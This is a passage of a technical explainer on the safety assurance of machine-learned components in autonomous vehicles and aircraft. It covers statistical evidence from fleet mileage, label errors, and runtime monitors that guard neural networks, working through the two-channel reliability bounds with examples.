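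Dong and colleagues added three case studies. On a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises pipes, tanks and four other kinds of object, adversarial training reduced a standard detection score from 91.7% to 85.4% but improved the estimated pmi. On a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, adversarial training reduced the score from 98.8% to 80.1% and made the estimated pmi worse. The third study, of a medical decision tree with 11 inputs, provides the most direct check of the method. The method's result agreed with a direct estimate from 100,000 random samples, a check that does not exist for the image networks.

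### The safety argument

For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues use the pmi in a safety argument that starts from possible accidents. Analysts go through the data flows between components and ask what happens if a value is late, wrong or missing. In one resulting chain of events, the network misclassifies equipment on the seabed and the vehicle then comes too close to it. A fault tree combines such chains and assigns probabilities to them. The analysts work backwards from the tolerable probability of an accident to the highest acceptable pmi, and the cell calculation has to show that the network stays below it. Every assumption in the calculation becomes a claim that needs its own evidence.

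The argument is incomplete in two places. The tolerable probability should come from the record of the human divers and remote operators whom the vehicle replaces, but data on their performance are scarce. Dong and colleagues divide object detection into classifying an object when it first appears, locating it, doing so in time, and tracking it afterwards, but they work out the argument only for classification. A system that recognises a pedestrian at first sight and then loses track of them for two seconds would satisfy the claim about pmi.

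### When the profile is wrong or changes

Developers usually balance training data so that the network learns every category well. Such data do not represent the operational profile. A separate set of recordings from real use can correct this with moderate effort, because estimating a profile does not require labels.

The profile can also drift after release. In the three-cell example, if low sun becomes three times as common in autumn and full daylight correspondingly rarer, the pmi rises from 0.00068 to 0.00168, although the network has not changed. Dong and colleagues suggest re-estimating the profile continuously from the stream of inputs and adding a detector for sudden changes. This corrects the weights of known conditions, but if people start riding a new type of scooter, the developer also needs new labelled images and new estimates of the misclassification probability.

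Salako and Muhammad separate conditions more coarsely, by tagging each logged decision with the software version and the driving conditions, such as a dry city junction with traffic lights in daytime, at 10 to 15 metres per second. In their example, one category has 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the decisions are independent, these four failures give a 95% upper bound of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ failures per decision in that category. An assessor could reweight such bounds when the mix of conditions shifts, but a category with little data would have a loose bound, about 6 × 10⁻³ for 500 decisions without a failure.

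The cell size may also have to shrink as more data arrive, because the smallest distance between points with different labels can only decrease. In the Siemens example, the estimate of this distance was 0.004013 and the cells were 0.004 wide, so a single new point could put two labels into one cell.

### Wrong and disputed labels

Some images have no single true label. One person may see a pedestrian behind a hedge where another sees a shadow. Bensalem and colleagues call the resulting minimum error the Bayes error. No training method can reduce it, although better data collection can.

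Plain mistakes in the labels limit what a test can measure. Let e be the network's true error rate and q the share of wrong labels. With two possible labels and independent mistakes, the network and the label disagree on a share

m = e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q

of the images. If q is 1%, a perfect network disagrees with 1% of the labels, and a network with 99.9% accuracy disagrees with 1.098%. A tester who knew q exactly would need about 56,000 images for this difference to reach the usual threshold for 99% confidence. For an error rate of 10⁻⁶ it would take 56 billion images, compared with 4.6 million failure-free ones if the labels were perfect.

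In practice nobody knows q exactly. If q lies between 0.8% and 1.2%, a measured disagreement of 1.098% is consistent with any error rate from zero to 0.3%.

A partial remedy is to have experts recheck the images where the network and the label disagree. In a test of 10,000 images, they would recheck about 110 and find that the network was wrong in about ten. They would not see the images where the network and the label are wrong in the same way. If the mistakes are independent, these images account for a negligible 1% of the network's errors. But people and networks both have difficulty detecting a pedestrian in a dark coat at night. If the labellers overlooked half of the pedestrians that the network misses, the true miss rate would be twice the measured one, however many disagreements the experts rechecked.

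### Fleet mileage as a test of the whole vehicle

Counting crashes on public roads avoids most of these problems. Driving there exposes the cars to the actual operational profile, and injury crashes can be identified without labelling images. The largest record belongs to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. It puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies about 185 crashes for its cars and about 1,026 for human drivers.

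A count of 185 has a statistical uncertainty of only about 15%, so the result depends mainly on whether the comparison is fair. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is again lower, but the size of the benefit depends on which crashes and miles one counts.

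Estimates are less certain for rarer events. Over about 220 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark, a reduction of 94%, which implies about three crashes instead of fifty. A count of three is consistent with an expected number of up to 7.8 at 95% confidence, so the true reduction is at least 84% at that confidence level if the benchmark is exact.

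If a kind of event has never happened in N miles, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound on its rate of about 3/N per mile at 95% confidence. For 271.3 million miles, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at an average of 20 miles per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. A single event would raise the bound to about 4.7/N.

In their study of self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues use a rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatalities per mile for American drivers in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, a car maker needs 275 million fatality-free miles to show that its cars are at least as safe as these drivers. In conservative Bayesian inference, the required mileage depends on the assessor's prior belief. An assessor with 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one with 10% confidence needs 476 million.

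The method requires much more driving once people have died. In one comparison, the cars have had 43 fatalities, and the maker wants to show a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers. The classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative Bayesian one requires 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence.

### New software, new roads and other modules

All these figures are calculated as if the car and its conditions never changed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* accepts road tests as evidence for a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. If 271 million miles were spread evenly over 20 versions, the latest would have 13.6 million, and the upper bound on its rate of an event that never occurred would be 20 times higher than the bound from all the miles together. The hardware changes too. A photograph in *What California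 regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) shows a Chinese-built car with the sixth generation of Waymo's driving system.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence the miles driven by an old version provide for a new one. Their calculation starts with an assessor who has 90% confidence in the hundredfold goal and an old version that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
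|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million that the old version needed with no earlier record, because the assessor began with a strong belief that the old version met the goal but has only a weaker belief about how the new version compares with it. Unless the assessor is certain about that comparison, an extremely long record of the old version eventually weakens the case for the new one, because it increasingly suggests that the old version was exceptionally good and the new one is not.

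The same calculation applies when a car moves to another city. Salako and Muhammad describe more recent methods for handling such changes. One releases cars in stages, so that each period of safe operation supports a prediction for the next. Others reuse evidence from before a change when there is little data from after it.

Zhao and colleagues warn against measuring a car's safety by the fall in how often human supervisors take over, a trend that car makers sometimes cite. Supervisors miss some real dangers, intervene when they merely feel uneasy, and may pay less attention as the car improves. A falling trend also doesn't show that the latest update improved the car.

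The failure rate depends on the roads driven as much as on the software version. An older edition of Waymo's safety page compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets, and Quartz (2026) notes analysts' objection that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo had also begun to use freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. In November 2026 it stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) attributes the decision to repeated incidents in construction zones, after which California's regulators intervened.

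A system can have such a weakness and still perform excellently on average. If one mile in 10,000 led through a freeway construction zone, 271 million miles would include only about 27,000 miles in such zones. Even if no dangerous events occurred there, the data would only show that their rate in construction zones is below about one in 9,000 miles.

Inferring anything about a single network from the record of a whole car is harder still. A camera network may miss a pedestrian whom the laser scanner detects, and the error then doesn't appear in the crash statistics. If the other modules catch all but one in 10,000 of the network's dangerous errors, a crash rate of 10⁻⁸ per mile means that the network makes such an error every 10,000 miles. If they catch all but one in ten, it makes one every 10 million miles. The car's crash rate is the same in both cases, so a developer who wants the network's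 own failure rate has to log its outputs and check them against what was really there. A maker that installs the network in a car with a cheaper scanner cannot assume the same crash rate, because the new scanner may miss pedestrians that the old one detected.

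## A learned module guarded by a verified monitor

In a monitored architecture, a complex module performs the main task while a separate runtime monitor checks it and triggers a safe action, such as braking, when it detects danger. The monitor has to recognise danger but does not have to drive well, so engineers can often keep it simple enough to verify. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* explains that the aim is to limit how much of the system needs a high degree of trust.

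*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) gives two examples of a monitor. The simple one compares the distances measured by a laser scanner and a stereo camera, and the complex one is a full set of equations for safe driving. In aviation, engineers call this approach run-time assurance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) considers it the most likely near-term way to certify neural network controllers. One of its examples, Auto GCAS, guards a human pilot instead of a network and intervenes when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

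### Why multiplying two failure probabilities is wrong

Suppose a neural network that processes camera images and a second program can each apply the brakes, and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. Both would miss the same pedestrian only once in a million if their failures were independent, but they may fail on the same hard cases, as programs written by separate teams can.

Now suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to detect, and each channel misses a tenth of these and none of the others. Each channel still has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. Even if the channels fail independently within the hard group, both miss

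0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

of all pedestrians, a hundred times as many as the simple product suggests.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula:

P(both fail) = pfd₁ × pfd₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the channels' chances of failing on a particular demand, which vary with its difficulty. In the example, the covariance accounts for 99% of the total. Testers rarely know the covariance. A second fallible channel still helps, since 10⁻⁴ is better than 10⁻³, but it is hard to know how much.

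### Replacing failure with imperfection

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by considering whether the second channel is perfect rather than how often it fails. The idea came from Sizewell B, where the software-based protection system has a hard-wired backup so simple that it might contain no design faults.

Let A be the learned module and B the monitor, and suppose either can bring the system to a safe state. The argument has four steps:

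1. The system fails on a demand only if A and B both fail on it.
2. A perfect monitor never fails, so a joint failure requires A to fail and B to be imperfect.
3. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. The two are equal only in the worst case, where an imperfect monitor fails every time A does.
4. Whether A fails depends on which demand comes next, but B's perfection or imperfection is the same for every demand. For someone who knows both probabilities, learning that B is imperfect would not change the chance that A fails on the next demand, so the probabilities multiply.

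The result, with pnp as the monitor's probability of imperfection, is

P(system fails) ≤ pfd × pnp.

Zhao and colleagues explain the last step by adding a second urn to their urn of programs. The second urn holds every demand the system might meet, and draws from the two urns are independent. A hard demand makes an imperfect monitor more likely to fail without changing the probability that the monitor is imperfect.

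With a pfd of 10⁻³ and a pnp of 10⁻⁴, the bound is 10⁻⁷. The bound is an average over all the monitors that might have been built, so it does not predict the failure rate of one fleet. Of 10,000 such monitors, 9,999 would catch every failure of the network, but the remaining one might catch none, leaving its fleet with a pfd of 10⁻³.

The argument requires the monitor to be perfect, and a valid proof alone does not guarantee that. If the monitor can only be quasi-perfect, with a pfd of at most ε, Zhao and colleagues' bound becomes about ε + pfd × pnp, where pnp is now the probability that the monitor is not even quasi-perfect. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound in the example rises from 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

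### Doubts that affect both channels

In practice, an assessor has only beliefs about the two probabilities, and these beliefs may be linked. If the network fails during testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and then trust the monitor less too.

Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into one number, C, the assessor's probability that a common fault affects both channels. They assume that the system then fails on every demand, which gives

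P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pfd × pnp.

They consider values of C as low as 10⁻⁷ plausible, but suggest 10⁻⁵, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults. For the example,

10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁵.

C now accounts for 99% of the bound. The table shows how the bound depends on the monitor when the network's pfd is 10⁻³ and C is 10⁻⁵.

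| Monitor's pnp | Bound on system pfd | Share due to C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (certainly imperfect) | 1.01 × 10⁻³ | 1% |
| 10⁻² | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 50% |
| 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ | 99% |

Littlewood and Rushby use a pnp of 10⁻² in their example, while Rushby uses 10⁻³ in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*. Reducing pnp from 1 to 10⁻² lowers the bound by a factor of 50, but reducing it further to 10⁻⁴ only halves the bound. This helps assessors, because justifying a pnp of 10⁻² takes a far shorter record of perfect products than justifying 10⁻⁴.

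Much stricter targets cannot be met unless C is also lower. Zhao and colleagues cite a claimed pfd of 10⁻⁹ for the combined safety systems of a British reactor design, which would require a C ten thousand times below the recommended limit. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that claims of such extreme reliability may deserve suspicion, or that C may be too crude, because it combines real common faults with links between an assessor's beliefs.

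They also describe multiplying the claims and adding the doubts instead. An assessor who is 95% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that the pnp is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. This method needs no C, but it leaves a 15% doubt, with no limit on how bad the system might be if the claim is false, so the assessor cannot calculate an expected failure probability.

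### Continuous operation and shared sensors

Flight control and driving are continuous, so there the bound applies to a failure rate:

dangerous failures per hour ≤ M + F × pnp.

F is the rate at which the learned module behaves dangerously, and M is the rate of failures in anything the module and monitor share, such as a sensor. Littlewood and Rushby argue that C is unnecessary here if the monitor checks properties taken directly from the safety case, because those properties differ so much from the module's detailed requirements. Their argument is optimistic if the safety case is wrong, as Boeing's assumptions about pilots' reactions to MCAS were.

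Aviation guidelines already suggest building a Level A system from a Level C main channel and a Level A monitor. If the main channel just meets the Level C limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour and the monitor's pnp is 10⁻⁴, their product is 10⁻⁹, the Level A target. This design is attractive for learned modules because the draft aviation standard allows them only up to Level C. However, showing that the network meets the 10⁻⁵ limit would take about 460,000 failure-free hours at 99% confidence, and M would have to be far below 10⁻⁹.

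A shared sensor can easily break that last condition. A monitor that read the same angle-of-attack sensor as MCAS would have received the same false value. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident, caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from angle-of-attack data, as a reminder that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that shared timing or modelling errors can defeat both the check and the safe action that follows it.

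### A distance check on radar data

Suppose a car maker lets a simple radar check apply the brakes without consulting the network. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared from a speed of v metres per second needs v²/16 metres to stop, so the rule might be to brake whenever the radar reports a stationary object ahead at a distance

d < v²/16 + 5.

Both quantities are plain numbers, and a tool could prove that the code follows the rule for every pair of 16-bit values. A pnp of 10⁻² is believable for such a program.

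However, the proof is about radar readings rather than the pedestrians themselves. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a monitor checks a property that stands in for the real danger and may match it better on some occasions than on others, so they treat the match as a matter of reliability rather than perfection.

Suppose the radar gets no usable echo from one pedestrian in 100, and the network misses one in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both channels miss one pedestrian in 100,000. If the radar also misses every pedestrian that the network misses, the system misses one in 1,000, and the monitor provides no benefit. Imperfect code adds at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ to either figure. The theorem removed the covariance term for the software, but one remains for the sensors.

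In SMIRK the overlap would be complete, because the network processes an image only after the radar has detected something. If the radar misses a pedestrian, both channels miss that pedestrian. The radar check could act as a second channel only if the network processed every image.

### A learned detector of unfamiliar images

SMIRK also has a learned monitor, the second network, which rejects images unlike the training data. No formula defines "unlike", so engineers cannot prove that the monitor recognises every such image, and it will almost certainly miss some. Its pnp is therefore close to 1, so an assessor cannot use the theorem to claim credit for the monitor and has to measure how often both networks fail together.

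Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, made this kind of measurement for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways:

- The position monitor uses other sensors to check that the aircraft is inside the normal approach cone. It follows fixed rules, so engineers could verify it.
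- The image monitor compares brightness, colour saturation and two other properties with those of the training images.
- The feature monitor compares values inside the network with those recorded during correct detections.

The last column below follows from their results.

| Monitors in use | Wrong and accepted | Correct but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
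| Position | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Feature | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have left an error rate of 20.2% among the accepted images, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. The test required high precision in locating the runway and included images from outside the approach cone, so these figures do not predict performance on a normal landing. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

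The three monitors missed errors almost independently of one another. If they had been fully independent, the network's output would have been wrong but accepted on 10.0% of the images, and the measured figure was 10.5%. The feature monitor caught 20% of the network's errors on ordinary images, 34% on strongly brightened ones and only 6% under the heaviest random noise. Dario and colleagues explain that whatever disturbs the network also disturbs a monitor that reads the network's internal values. The image monitor caught every error under the heaviest noise, but only because it rejected every image.

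Bensalem and colleagues describe the extreme case of a monitor that blocks everything, which makes any network safe but useless. They propose a learned monitor and give it a statistical guarantee by grouping past decisions into boxes and bounding the error rate in each. They leave deriving the combined bound to future work.

### When the network improves and the car gets worse

Engineers often estimate a monitor's coverage, the share of dangerous situations in which it prevents an accident, and multiply the network's rate of dangerous errors by one minus the coverage. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tests whether the coverage stays the same when the network learns.

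They trained a network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions along the way. A separate monitor, which contained no machine learning, used a laser scanner to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, and the researchers then replayed the runs with the monitor active during the last two seconds before each crash. The results for the second and fifth versions, with twice the normal number of vehicles, were:

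| Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Share prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

The fifth version was safer without the monitor but crashed 18% more often with it. It had learned to avoid many of the situations the monitor handled well, so a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for the monitor. An assessor who reused the coverage measured on the second version would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels.

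These cars were far worse than any real product, and Terrosi and colleagues claim only that the effect can happen, not that it is common. The effect is still a serious problem for learned modules, because developers retrain them often and would have to retest the whole system each time.

If a possibly perfect monitor is in fact perfect, it catches every dangerous error of every version of the network, so its pnp still applies after retraining and only the network's pfd needs a new estimate. This advantage does not extend to sensors or brakes. If the new version's errors occur mainly where the radar detects nothing, even a perfect monitor program that relies on the radar will miss most of them.

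### Unnecessary interventions

The same check can reduce one kind of failure and increase the other. SMIRK's checks can only prevent braking, so they reduce ghost braking but may cause the car to miss more pedestrians. A radar check that can brake by itself has the opposite effects. An assessor therefore needs a second number for the monitor, the rate at which it intervenes without need. Littlewood and Rushby bound this rate by

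M₂ + F₂ × pnp₂.

M₂ covers shared mechanisms, pnp₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that causes unnecessary interventions, and F₂ is the rate of such interventions if it has one. Suppose the limit for ghost braking is 10⁻⁷ per hour and 4,600 hours of testing without a false alarm support an F₂ of 10⁻³ per hour. Then pnp₂ can be at most 10⁻⁴, even if M₂ is zero. This is 100 times stricter than the 10⁻² that was enough for missed pedestrians, because no other channel can cancel a false alarm.

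The bound covers only faults in the monitor, but a monitor can meet its requirements exactly and still intervene at the wrong moment. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while.

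Precautions against false alarms can also suppress correct ones. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. A fault in the computer controlling the fuel pumps prevented its commands from reaching them. A separate monitor could detect the low fuel level, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier and probably caused few false alarms.

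The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how much harm they do. If a missed danger is a hundred times as harmful as an unnecessary intervention, a monitor that prevents one missed danger every 100,000 hours does more harm than good if it intervenes unnecessarily more than once every 1,000 hours. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, the monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the safe time steps. At ten steps a second, that is about 140 to 360 an hour, although several in a row may belong to one event. The simulation ignored the consequences of false alarms, so it could show only the monitor's benefits.

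### Monitored networks in practice

Engineers have built several such systems, but the published measurements do not yet include a pnp or a joint failure probability. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes surrounding a learned component with monitors and a safe alternative, so that unexpected behavior in the component cannot affect safety. By 2022, engineers had flown a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a more demanding planned test, in which a network flies an aircraft into formation with another. Monitors would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area, and a safety pilot could take over at any time.

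*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system for taxiing aircraft in which a network looks for no-entry signs and warns the pilots. The pilots are primarily responsible for spotting the signs, and the learned module is an extra layer of protection, so its target is modest. The requirements allow the network to contribute up to 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures to detect a sign per flight, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign if a flight passes two.

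*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) uses a monitor to check a neural controller's safety certificate while the controller is running. The certificate is a learned function intended to show that the system will stay safe. This avoids having to prove the certificate for every possible state in advance, and in a case study of two satellites meeting in orbit, the checks added little computing time. However, a warning is useful only if there is still time to act on it.

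*LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into monitors for learned robot controllers. In simulation, the monitors intervened at a rate of at most 0.5% on every task and did not make the robots less successful. For most tasks, the safety layer itself recorded the violations, so a danger that no rule describes would not appear in the results. Only one experiment, on pouring, checked the outcome separately.

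The monitor must also bring the system to safety once it detects danger. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) added a monitor to a driving system and examined the remaining failures. Most occurred after the monitor had triggered the fallback controller, which could not always recover in dense traffic. In the two-channel theorem, such a case counts as a failure of the monitor channel, even if its detection software is perfect. An assessor who claims a low pnp for the whole channel therefore has to show that the safe action works in every situation that can trigger it.
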